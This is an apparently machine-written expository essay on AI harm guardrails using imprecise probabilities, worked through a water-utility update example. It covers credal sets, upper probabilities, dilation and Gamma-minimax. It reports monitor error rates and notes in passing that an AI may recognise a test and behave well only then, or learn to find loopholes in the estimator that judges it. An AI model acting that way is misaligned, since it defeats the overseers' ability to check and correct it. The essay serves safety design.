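# Imprecise probabilities and worst-case upper bounds in AI harm guardrails

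## How a guardrail uses a probability of harm, and why one number may not be enough

A guardrail is a check that runs while an AI system is working and allows or refuses each action or answer the system proposes. Guardrails are most clearly needed for agents, which are AI systems that can run commands, move files, send messages and change settings on other machines. An agent may propose a damaging action because it misread its instructions, because an attacker hid text in a web page it read, or because training gave it aims that nobody intended. In each case, the guardrail has to stop the action before it takes effect.

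Testing an AI before release does not replace a guardrail. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes such tests as spot checks. Bad behaviour in a test is a reason to act, but passing does not guarantee good behaviour after release, because conditions may differ, an attacker may try something the testers did not, or the AI may have recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted. He therefore proposes judging each action when it comes up.

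*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines this check precisely. Someone first specifies a harm event, H, which either happens or does not. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability of H if the action goes ahead, given the context (the present situation and what has happened so far). It refuses the action if the estimate is higher than a cutoff, C. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same rule for a "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. It adds a refusal for questions whose premise has almost no chance of being true, since a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined.

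The value of C depends on the losses from refusing an action and from allowing a harmful one. Suppose refusing an action causes a loss of R, whether or not the action would have done harm, and allowing a harmful action causes a loss of L. Allowing an action with harm probability p then causes an average loss of p × L, so refusing causes the smaller loss whenever p is greater than R/L. Under these simple assumptions, a cutoff of 0.045 treats allowing a harmful action as about 22 times as bad as refusing an action.

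A guardrail can make two errors: allowing an action that does harm (allowed harm) or refusing one that would have done none (needless refusal). Unless the estimates improve, moving C only trades one error for the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both errors. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode a separate model checks the riskier commands and answers yes or no, without stating a probability. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff and let through 6.6% of dangerous commands in a separate set of 52. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flagged, reduced needless refusals to 0.4% but raised allowed harm to 17%, a rough figure because it rests on 52 cases.

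Human reviewers do not obviously do better than guardrails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which the researchers had swapped for a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the guardrail blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the study itself, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

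Needless refusals tend to cluster where harmless and harmful actions look alike. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail model that judges each step of an agent's work, sorts 575 of the model's errors by cause. Of the 307 needless refusals, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% were cases in which the agent safely handled something suspicious. The causes of the 268 misses were more varied. The most common, at 19.8%, was malicious intent that the model failed to detect.

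### An update for a water utility

Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software update on the controllers that run a water utility's pumps, and no person has reviewed the update. Let H be the event that the utility loses water pressure or control of its pumps within a day.

This kind of harm has already happened. According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states have reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July 2026, after attackers reached controllers exposed to the internet. The effects included lost pressure and flooding, and the FBI warned that low pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Human attackers caused these incidents, but a bad update could have much the same effects. Refusing a good update can also lead to harm, because the update may fix the vulnerability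 an attacker would use. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners warn that AI alarm errors can cause needless downtime. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial control systems. On a plain reading, that advice covers language-model guardrails as well as agents, so the example is only a test of reasoning and doesn't recommend a way to run a utility.

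The update's behavior is uncertain, so the guardrail estimates the probability of H using a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis (also called a "theory" in the technical papers) assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every action. It starts with a weight, its prior, which reflects how credible it was before the evidence came in. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed evidence, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. If there are only two hypotheses, with equal priors, and the logs from a trial installation were three times as probable under one as under the other, their posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

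Say that the guardrail arrives at five hypotheses about the update. The descriptions are shorthand for what each one implies in this case.

| Hypothesis | What it implies about the update | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A routine fix | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | A small fault that operators would normally catch | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
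| 3 | A conflict with some of the older controllers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | A change that disables the pumps' shutdown logic | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.0240 |
| 5 | Code from an attacker | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.0411 |

The total in the last column, 0.0411, is the posterior average, which is the usual point estimate. It averages the harm probability over the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The upper probability is the highest probability that any member of a set gives to the event, here 0.9, and the lower probability is the lowest, here 0.001. With C at 0.045, a guardrail allows the update if it uses the posterior average and refuses it if it uses the upper probability.

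Hypotheses 4 and 5 hold a twentieth of the total weight but contribute four fifths of the average, so the average is sensitive where the evidence is thinnest. Moving one hundredth of the total weight from hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 4 raises the average to 0.0471, which is above the cutoff. The upper probability does not change. This insensitivity to weight is also a drawback, because the upper probability would still be 0.9 if hypothesis 5 had a weight of one in a million, unless some rule excluded that hypothesis first.

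In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a committee to explain the difference between averaging estimates of harm and taking the highest one. Every member holds a theory that fits the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates amounts to a vote, which fails when the correct member is in a minority that predicts harm. Using the highest estimate instead guarantees a figure at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided the correct member is on the committee. Real hypotheses are not equally credible, so a workable rule must also determine which ones are plausible enough to include.

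### What the average leaves out

Risk analysts separate randomness (aleatory uncertainty) from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). More information can reduce ignorance, but randomness remains even for someone who knows everything relevant about the system. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the mixture with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. A natural estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of seen faces that have one. But only one face is certain to have a star, which gives 1/6, and as many as four could have one, which gives 4/6. Lohn calls these two measures Belief and Plausibility. For this die, they are also the lower and upper probabilities over all the dice that fit what you saw. Lohn cautions that they do not always bound a probability, for instance when experts contradict each other.

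In the water example, the harm probability within each hypothesis represents randomness, and the spread of weight over the hypotheses represents ignorance. Averaging combines the two, which loses information that matters for some decisions. Suppose the agent sends the update to 25 similar utilities at once. If the 0.0411 were pure chance, independent at each utility, there would be a 65% chance of harm at one or more utilities and practically no chance of harm at more than half of them. Now suppose instead that one of the five hypotheses is true for all the utilities, and that chance operates independently at each utility only within that hypothesis. The chance of harm at one or more utilities drops to about 19%, because most of the weight is on hypotheses under which the update is nearly safe, but the chance of harm at more than half rises to about 4%. The expected number of harmed utilities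 is about one in both cases.

Bayesian reasoning produced every figure in the comparison, so the comparison is not an argument against it. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends the view that probability is always a degree of belief, whatever the source of the uncertainty, and someone who wants only to minimize expected loss on a single update needs no number other than 0.0411. Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as random until someone knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, an engineer who tested the update on the older controllers would resolve much of the uncertainty behind the 0.05 in hypothesis 3.

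People often treat known and unknown odds differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a problem from Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities makes both choices the best bet, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Both choices can be explained as caution if the probability of blue is allowed to lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The encyclopedia also reports a reply from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people instead suspect that whoever is offering the bet has an advantage. That suspicion may be sound for a guardrail, because an agent could learn to find loopholes in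 the estimator that judges its proposals. Bengio and his co-authors leave it as an open problem how to make sure that this has not happened.

All of this takes the five weights and five harm probabilities as given, and checking them is the harder problem. The usual way to check a probability is to collect many cases that received the same estimate and count how often the event followed. Anthropic could measure its error rates this way because everyday mistakes are common enough to count. The method fails for very rare harms because it would require too many trials. Butler and Finelli reached that conclusion at NASA about software on which lives depend, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. An unprecedented harm has no past cases to count.

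Expert judgement is a poor substitute so far. Lohn cites a study in which one group of forecasters put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and another at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues for the claim in its title. A guardrail needs probabilities for much narrower questions. Good records exist for some of these, but probably not for how the shutdown logic of one utility's pumps will behave under an update that nobody has reviewed.

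Some harms are missing from the list altogether, like a sixth row left out of the table. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the relevant events for frontier AI, let alone assign them probabilities. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent guardrail design from Bengio's group, which still uses a single estimate. The system withholds an answer when giving it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much compared with staying silent. The paper argues for safety relative to the posterior, meaning relative to what someone could reasonably anticipate from the available data, and excludes harms from honest mistakes caused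 by a lack of data. If hypothesis 4 is true but the data left it with too little weight, such a guarantee does not help the utility.

Refusing based on the highest harm probability would protect the utility in that case, and nobody would have to defend a weight of 0.04 over one of 0.05. But somebody would have to defend the list of hypotheses. They would have to argue that it includes the truth, or a hypothesis that gives at least as high a probability of harm, and that a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 should be enough to block the update. Does using the worst case instead of the average remove the need to validate the guardrail's numbers, or does it move that need to the choice of hypotheses?

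## Sets of probabilities and how evidence changes them

A guardrail that refuses based on the worst-case probability of harm needs a set of probabilities from which to take the highest. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who discussed such sets in a 1980 book, called them credal sets. The statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gives the standard account of their theory, which includes conditions for a set to be consistent and a rule for updating it on new evidence.

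### Credal sets and their corners

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, each of which counts as a plausible description of the world. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so some member attains the highest probability of an event and some member attains the lowest.

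In the water-utility example, all the possible ways to distribute weight among the five hypotheses form a credal set with five corners, each of which puts all the weight on one hypothesis. The posterior average of 0.0411 comes from one member of this set. The upper probability of 0.9 comes from the corner for hypothesis 5, code from an attacker. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the highest probability of harm always occurs at a corner, and a guardrail needs to check only the corners.

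*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a programming language that computes with credal sets. Its example is a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, where each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Setting each probability to one of its two extremes gives four combinations, and across them the probability that the robot stops halfway ranges from 0.18 to 0.48. If stopping halfway would leave the robot in the middle of a road, 0.48 is the upper probability of harm. The number of combinations doubles with every additional unknown probability, so a long task soon has too many to check one by one.

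Their language offers two shortcuts. One carries intervals through the calculation and returns bounds that are always correct but may be wider than necessary, which would cause a guardrail to refuse needlessly. The other searches step by step for the worst combination. If the search stopped too early, it would return a figure below the true upper probability, and the guardrail could then allow an action that the true figure would have led it to refuse.

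### Upper and lower previsions as prices

Walley interpreted the numbers as prices at which a person would buy or sell a gamble, meaning a reward that depends on an uncertain outcome. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price you would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which you would sell it. Strictly, each is a limit, and you need not be willing to trade at exactly that price. In ordinary probability theory the two prices are equal, so every gamble has a fair price. Walley allowed a gap between them, where you would neither buy nor sell.

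For a yes-or-no event, the gamble is a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and the two previsions are the event's lower and upper probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if the water utility loses pressure or control of its pumps. Someone whose lower and upper probabilities for that event are 0.01 and 0.05 would buy the ticket for up to $10 and sell it for $50 or more.

Selling a gamble f is the same as buying −f, so the upper prevision of f is minus the lower prevision of −f. For events, the upper probability of H equals 1 minus the lower probability of "not H". This relation is called conjugacy. It means that an argument that harm has a probability of at most 0.05 is also an argument that safety has a probability of at least 0.95.

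Some combinations of prices guarantee a loss whatever happens. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, imagines a contestant named Jack who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. A second pays 9,000 for black, 5,000 for red and nothing for green. If Jack pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he faces a sure loss, because he has spent 10,500 euros to win at most 10,000. Upper probabilities that are too low can also lead to a sure loss. Course slides from NC State (2022) describe someone who sells tickets on four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, for $0.20 each. Each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens, so the seller collects $0.80 and always pays out $1. No probability distribution satisfies those four upper limits, since the four probabilities must add up to 1.

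Avoiding sure loss is a minimum requirement, and coherence is a stronger one. Under coherence, your stated price for a gamble must be the best one that your other prices imply. Suppose Jack says he will sell the second prize only for more than 6,000 euros, but is willing to buy the first prize for 5,000. Selling the second prize for 5,000 would leave him at least as well off as buying the first for 5,000, whichever colour he draws. His price for the first prize therefore commits him to selling the second for anything above 5,000, so the figure of 6,000 is incoherent.

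Suppose a guardrail assigns upper probabilities of 0.03 to lost pressure, 0.02 to lost pump control and 0.10 to H, the event that at least one of them happens. The first two figures imply that H has a probability of at most 0.05, so the 0.10 is incoherent and may cause refusals that the guardrail's own estimates do not support. An upper probability of 0.01 for H would be worse. H is at least as probable as lost pressure alone, so either the 0.01 is too low or the 0.03 is higher than it needs to be.

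The lower-envelope theorem connects prices to sets. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) states that a lower prevision is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of some set of probability distributions, meaning that the lower prevision of each gamble is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. Each coherent lower prevision defined on all gambles corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set. Anyone who quotes coherent prices is therefore reasoning as if they had a credal set.

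The correspondence fails if you keep only the upper and lower probabilities of events. Walley gives the example of a football match in which someone judges that a win is no more probable than not, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle. They give a win a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. But these intervals also allow distributions that violate the judgements. If you then learn that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the original set but only 2/5 under the intervals. A guardrail that stored only its bounds between steps of a task would lose information in the same way and refuse more often than its evidence required.

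A set of probabilities can be coherent without fitting the evidence. For example, a single distribution chosen arbitrarily is coherent, and so is the set of all distributions, which gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Miranda distinguishes a model's internal consistency, which coherence covers, from its agreement with the evidence, and notes Walley's own view that coherence may be too weak to fully capture rational reasoning.

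### Building a set

The simplest way to build a credal set is to start from one distribution and admit that it may be partly wrong. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. Let P0 be the starting distribution and ε a number between 0 and 1. The set contains every mixture of the form (1 − ε) × P0 + ε × R, where R can be any distribution at all. The upper probability of H occurs when R makes H certain, and the lower probability when R makes it impossible:

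- upper probability of H = (1 − ε) × P0(H) + ε
- lower probability of H = (1 − ε) × P0(H)

If P0(H) is the water utility's average of 0.0411 and ε is 0.01, the upper probability is 0.051. This exceeds C, which is 0.045, so the guardrail refuses the update. It would allow the update only if ε were no more than about 0.004. Even an action with P0(H) = 0 gets an upper probability of ε, so a guardrail with ε above 0.045 would refuse everything. The choice of ε reflects how far to trust P0, and for unprecedented harms that is about as hard to check as P0 itself.

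Another method, Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model from the 1990s, suits cases with a record of trials. Each member of the set is calculated by adding s imaginary trials to the real ones. The fraction t of imaginary trials that end in harm varies between members and can take any value between 0 and 1. After n real trials with k harms, a member's probability of harm in the next trial is (k + s × t) / (n + s). The upper probability is therefore (k + s) / (n + s), and the lower probability is k / (n + s).

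Suppose 1,000 similar updates have caused no harm, and s is 2, a common choice. The upper probability is 2/1002, or about 0.002, and the lower probability is 0. A precise Bayesian who started with t at one half would get 1/1002, half the upper probability. With no harms on record, it takes 43 trials to bring the upper probability below the cutoff of 0.045, and about two million to bring it below one in a million. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with life-critical software. The model also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones. This assumption fails for an update from an attacker, and no choice of s corrects for that.

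Imprecision can also come from not knowing how two events are related, even when the probability of each is exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability that both happen is at most the smaller of the two probabilities, and at least their sum minus 1 (or 0, if that is negative). Suppose the operators fail to catch a bad update 5% of the time and the pumps' shutdown logic fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen together 0.25% of the time. If nobody knows how they are related, the upper probability is 5%, twenty times as high. With C at 0.045, this difference determines whether the guardrail allows an update known to be bad. Arguments that rely on several layers of protection often assume the layers fail independently, and a credal set makes that assumption visible.

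### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from evidence instead of a set of distributions. Lohn writes the evidence about his partly seen die as a triplet of 1/6 certainty for a star, 2/6 certainty against and 3/6 ignorance. Belief is the first number (1/6), and plausibility is the first plus the third (4/6). The ordinary estimate of 1/3 leaves out the unknown faces by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

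For a single body of evidence like this one, the two measures fit the theory of credal sets. Walley notes that belief functions are a special kind of coherent lower probability, so each one gives the lowest probabilities across some set of distributions. Not every coherent lower probability is a belief function, and he reports that most of the lower probabilities he has met in applications are too general for belief functions to represent. Lohn warns that the fit can break down when someone combines evidence from conflicting sources.

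His example involves two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If they are also 85% and 80% confident that no catastrophe will happen, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility both become 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.32. If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% instead represent ignorance, there is no conflict, and both rules give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1.

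Lohn presents these as general illustrations about AI risk. Applying a guardrail with C = 0.045 to the same numbers shows how much the result depends on the method. The last row treats the two experts as the extreme points of a credal set.

| How the two experts' figures are combined | Lower figure | Upper figure | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is certainty of no harm, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 | Allow |
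| Remainder is certainty of no harm, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 | Refuse |
| Remainder is ignorance, either rule | 0.32 | 1 | Refuse |
| Credal set containing both experts | 0.15 | 0.20 | Refuse |

Dempster's rule produces a plausibility below either expert's figure. This makes sense if the experts have independent evidence, because each then adds a separate reason to expect no catastrophe, but not if they have read the same articles. For that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that gives a result between the two experts' figures. Lohn calls the varied and sometimes strange results of these methods an important shortcoming. For a guardrail, the danger is that someone will mistake 0.042 for a worst case. A plausibility can serve as an upper probability only if the people who computed it can say which distributions it bounds.

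### Updating every member at once

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member and take the highest and lowest results. Walley's generalized Bayes rule gives the same answer in terms of prices. Under this rule, the lower prevision of a gamble f given an event B is the price c at which the gamble "receive f minus c if B happens, and nothing otherwise" has a lower prevision of zero. This price is unique as long as the lower probability of B is above zero.

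*Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, a 2014 textbook, distinguishes two readings of the price you would pay for a deal given an event B in its section on *Conditional lower previsions*. It may be what you would pay now for a deal that only goes ahead if B happens, or what you would pay after learning that B has happened. A guardrail whose designers fix its responses in advance corresponds to the first reading, and one that recomputes its set of probabilities as logs come in corresponds to the second. The two lead to the same refusals only if the guardrail updates as planned.

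Suppose the update is either sound or bad, and the distributions in the set give "bad" a prior probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A trial installation then produces logs that are three times as probable if the update is sound as if it is bad. Bayes' rule divides the odds of "bad" by three for every distribution in the set, so the highest probability of "bad" falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the lowest from 0.1 to about 0.036.

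Suppose a bad update causes harm with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.001. The lowest probability of harm in the set falls below the cutoff of 0.045 after one such batch of logs, while the highest takes three independent batches. Using the upper probability therefore delays the update but doesn't block it forever. The highest odds that the update is bad are nine times the lowest both before and after the logs, so the probabilities that it is bad converge only because they all approach zero.

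The probability of the evidence under each hypothesis may itself be uncertain. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) extends an earlier result by Wasserman and Kadane to cover this case. Its upper bound for a hypothesis uses the highest probability the evidence could have if the hypothesis is true and the lowest it could have if the hypothesis is false. The bound is exact if the prior upper probability is concave. Updating preserves concavity, so a system can apply the rule repeatedly. For example, if the logs have a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 under a bad update and between 0.3 and 0.5 under a sound one, the upper probability that the update is bad falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. If the logs might be as likely under a bad update as under a sound one, it does not fall.

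If the true distribution is in the set, generalized Bayes guarantees that, in the long run, harm follows at most a fraction C of the actions the guardrail allows. This is because the guardrail allows an action only when the upper probability of H given the evidence is at most C, so the true probability given that evidence is also at most C. Another set of slides from the NC State course lists this kind of reliability among the method's properties, along with coherence and a tendency to be inefficient, meaning that the bounds are often wider than necessary. In a guardrail, overly wide bounds cause needless refusals.

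### Dilation: when evidence widens the interval

Evidence can also push the bounds apart. Suppose a fair coin X and a second coin Y are tossed independently, and Y lands heads with an unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Under every distribution in the set, X has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. Someone who has seen both coins then tells you only that they match. The probability of two heads is p/2 and the probability of two tails is (1 − p)/2, so the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever p is. The probability that X is heads given a match is therefore (p/2) ÷ (1/2), which is p. Learning that the coins match has widened the probability that X is heads from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1.

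If you were told that the coins differ, the effect would be the same, because the probability would then be 1 − p. Statisticians call this widening dilation. The philosopher Roger White made it prominent with an example in which someone paints a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin. He objected that if you know your probability will be spread from 0 to 1 whichever message you receive, it should already be spread from 0 to 1. That follows from a widely held principle that your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later.

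Defenders of credal sets reply that each member does obey this principle. For a member with p = 0.8, the updated probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, which averages to 1/2. The set was also imprecise from the start, since the probability that X is heads and the coins match already ranged from 0 to 1/2. Anna Mahtani's survey *Imprecise Probabilities* adds an argument that uses a claim you do know something about. If the claim painted on the coin is that you have just won the lottery, and the coin lands with that side up, you learn a lot about which side was heads. An unfamiliar claim also gives you relevant evidence, but you don't know whether it favors heads or tails.

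These replies show that dilation is consistent, but it is still inconvenient for a guardrail. Suppose good records put the probability of H at exactly 0.02, so a guardrail with C at 0.045 would allow the update. Before it does, a monitoring tool predicts whether H will happen. Let q be the probability that the prediction is correct, which is the same whether or not H will happen. An attacker may have tampered with the tool, so we can only justify saying that q lies between 0.25 and 0.99.

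The upper probability of H rises to 0.67 if the tool predicts harm and to 0.058 if it predicts no harm. It rises in the second case because a tool with q at 0.25 is wrong more often than right, so its prediction of no harm is evidence of harm. Both figures are above the cutoff, so the guardrail will refuse the update whatever the tool predicts, although it would have allowed the update without the tool.

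I. J. Good showed that a precise Bayesian who maximizes expected value is never worse off on average for looking at free information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, dilation undermines this result to some extent, although Bradley and Steele think part of it survives. In the example, the practical remedy is to establish that the tool is no worse than chance. If q is at least 0.5, a prediction of no harm leaves the upper probability at 0.02 and the update goes ahead. Connecting a guardrail to more sources of information can therefore make it refuse more often, unless someone can put limits on how unreliable each source is.

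Because of dilation, the width of the interval also cannot measure how much evidence there is. The fair coin had a precise probability before anyone had tossed it, because of its symmetry. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other may leave a wide interval, although together they supply more evidence than either would alone.

### Inertia: when evidence changes nothing

Suppose you are completely ignorant about two rival hypotheses, so your set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for the first one. Its odds then range from zero to infinity. Evidence multiplies each member's odds by the same factor, and unless that factor is zero or infinity, the range doesn't change and the posterior interval is still 0 to 1. Levi had discussed this problem by 1980, and philosophers now call it belief inertia.

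Mahtani describes a coin that you draw from a bag of coins with unknown biases. You toss it 24 times and get heads every time. If the probability functions in your set initially assigned every value strictly between 0 and 1 to heads on the 25th toss, they still do. Some of them assign a higher probability after each head, but for any probability above 0, however low, at least one function assigns it after all 24 heads.

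This result follows from the rule that your probabilities should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, which sounds like the most honest way to choose a set. White calls this rule the chance grounding thesis, though he doesn't endorse it. A coin that almost always lands tails can still land heads 24 times in a row, so the evidence never strictly rules such a coin out. A guardrail's designers might adopt the rule because it spares them from defending a prior.

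In the water example, the set would have five corners. Its upper probability of harm is 0.9, which comes from the corner that puts all its weight on hypothesis 5. Evidence never moves that corner, because Bayes' rule cannot shift weight to a hypothesis that has none. After a thousand harmless installations of the same update, the upper probability is still 0.9. A guardrail that takes the highest probability over a fixed list of hypotheses will therefore always refuse an action if any hypothesis on the list assigns it a high probability of harm.

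Walley was not troubled by the problem. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he calls complete ignorance "a rather trivial state of uncertainty" and says that sets close to it can still learn. Before the first toss, his imprecise Dirichlet model gives the probability of heads an interval from 0 to 1. After 24 heads in a row, with the parameter s set to 2, the interval runs from 24/26 (about 0.92) to 1. The model learns because s limits how slowly any member of the set can change with evidence, but that limit is an assumption that does not come from the data.

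Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, takes another approach. He starts from complete ignorance and replaces Bayes' rule with a method he designed so that its statements are reliable over repeated samples. He also cites a theorem by Balch and colleagues as an argument against precise probabilities. The theorem shows that for any method that turns data into a probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity, there are false hypotheses to which the method will give high probability as often as you like. It doesn't show that "this update is safe" is one of them, but it does mean that a precise posterior cannot be reliable about every hypothesis when there is no real prior information.

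### Discarding members that fit badly

A more direct fix is to drop members of the set that the evidence contradicts. The mildest version removes only those that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Walley's example has two coin tosses that are each fair but may depend on each other in an unknown way. Suppose you learn that both tosses came out the same. One extreme member of the set, under which the tosses always differ, gives this a probability of zero. Generalized Bayes then has no unique answer, since any lower probability of heads from 0 to 1/2 is coherent with the original set. A modified rule that Walley studied amounts to removing that member, and it gives exactly 1/2.

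Hypotheses about real systems rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so a useful rule for discarding hypotheses needs a threshold above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions proposals by Wilson and by Cattaneo that inspire such a rule, and says that more work would be needed to make it precise. A simple version for the water utility would drop any hypothesis that made the evidence less than a hundredth as probable as the best-fitting hypothesis did, and then consider every weighting of the rest.

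Suppose engineers install the update repeatedly on a test system, and the installations are independent and cause no harm. Hypothesis 5 gives each harmless result a probability of only 0.1 and drops out after three installations. Hypothesis 4, the disabled shutdown logic, drops out after six. Hypothesis 3, the conflict with older controllers, has a harm probability of 0.05 and drops out only after 92. Only hypotheses 1 and 2 are then left, so the upper probability falls to 0.01 and the guardrail allows the update.

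This version of the rule needs no prior weights, but it can discard the true hypothesis. If hypothesis 3 is true, 92 harmless installations in a row will still happen about once in 112 attempts, and the guardrail will then have removed hypothesis 3 and lost its guarantee. A stricter threshold makes that mistake less likely but requires more evidence to remove a hypothesis. Removing hypothesis 3 takes 46 harmless installations with the threshold at a tenth and 138 with it at a thousandth. The evidence doesn't determine which threshold to use. The harm bound that Bengio and colleagues propose discards hypotheses by posterior weight, so it also depends on the prior.

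The rule can only remove hypotheses that predicted the evidence badly. One hypothesis might be that the attacker's code does nothing on a test system but disables the pumps once it detects a working utility. This hypothesis gives every harmless test a probability of 1, so it fits the evidence better than the hypothesis that the code is a routine fix. If someone included it in the set at the start, it stays there however long the testing goes on.

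## From a set of probabilities to a refusal: Gamma-minimax and its rivals

A credal set gives a guardrail a range of harm probabilities, but the guardrail still has to allow the action or refuse it. Gamma-minimax picks the option whose largest expected loss over the set is smallest. Gamma (Γ) is the statisticians' symbol for the set of priors. When outcomes are measured as gains instead of losses, the same rule is called Gamma-maximin, or maxmin expected utility.

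### The cutoff as a ratio of losses

Suppose again that refusing an action causes a loss of R and allowing a harmful one causes a loss of L. Under a member of the set that gives harm a probability of p, allowing the action has an expected loss of p × L. That figure is largest for the member with the highest p, so the worst expected loss of allowing is the upper probability of harm times L. Refusing has an expected loss of R under every member. Gamma-minimax therefore allows the action only if

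upper probability of H × L ≤ R, which is the same as upper probability of H ≤ R/L.

The cutoff C is R/L, as it was for a single estimate. If harm at the water utility would cost $1,000,000 and refusing the update costs $45,000, C is 0.045.

The width of the set expresses how little the designers know, and C expresses what is at stake. Designers who lower C because they distrust their probabilities count the same ignorance twice, since the upper probability already allows for it. Even a cutoff chosen by feel implies a ratio of losses. A C of one in a million means that an allowed harm is a million times as bad as a refusal. That may be right for a catastrophe, but under Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s set to 2, the upper probability falls that low only after about two million harmless trials, so the guardrail would refuse almost any new kind of action.

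### When refusing can also cause harm

Refusing the update can also lead to harm, because the update may fix a flaw that attackers would use. Let a be the probability of H if the guardrail allows the update, and r the probability of H if it refuses. The expected loss is a × L for allowing and R + r × L for refusing. Under any single distribution, allowing has the smaller expected loss when a − r is less than R/L. The cutoff therefore applies only to the probability of harm that the update adds.

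With a set of distributions, a guardrail can either compare the worst case of allowing with the worst case of refusing, or take the worst case of the difference in expected loss between allowing and refusing. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the set has two extreme members. Under one, the update is faulty, and H has a probability of 0.10 if the utility installs it and 0.01 if it doesn't. Under the other, attackers are already using the old flaw, and H has a probability of 0.01 if the utility installs the update and 0.12 if it doesn't. The table shows the expected losses in thousands of dollars.

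| | Update is faulty | Attackers are using the old flaw | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Refuse | 55 | 165 | 165 |
| Extra loss from allowing | 45 | −155 | 45 |

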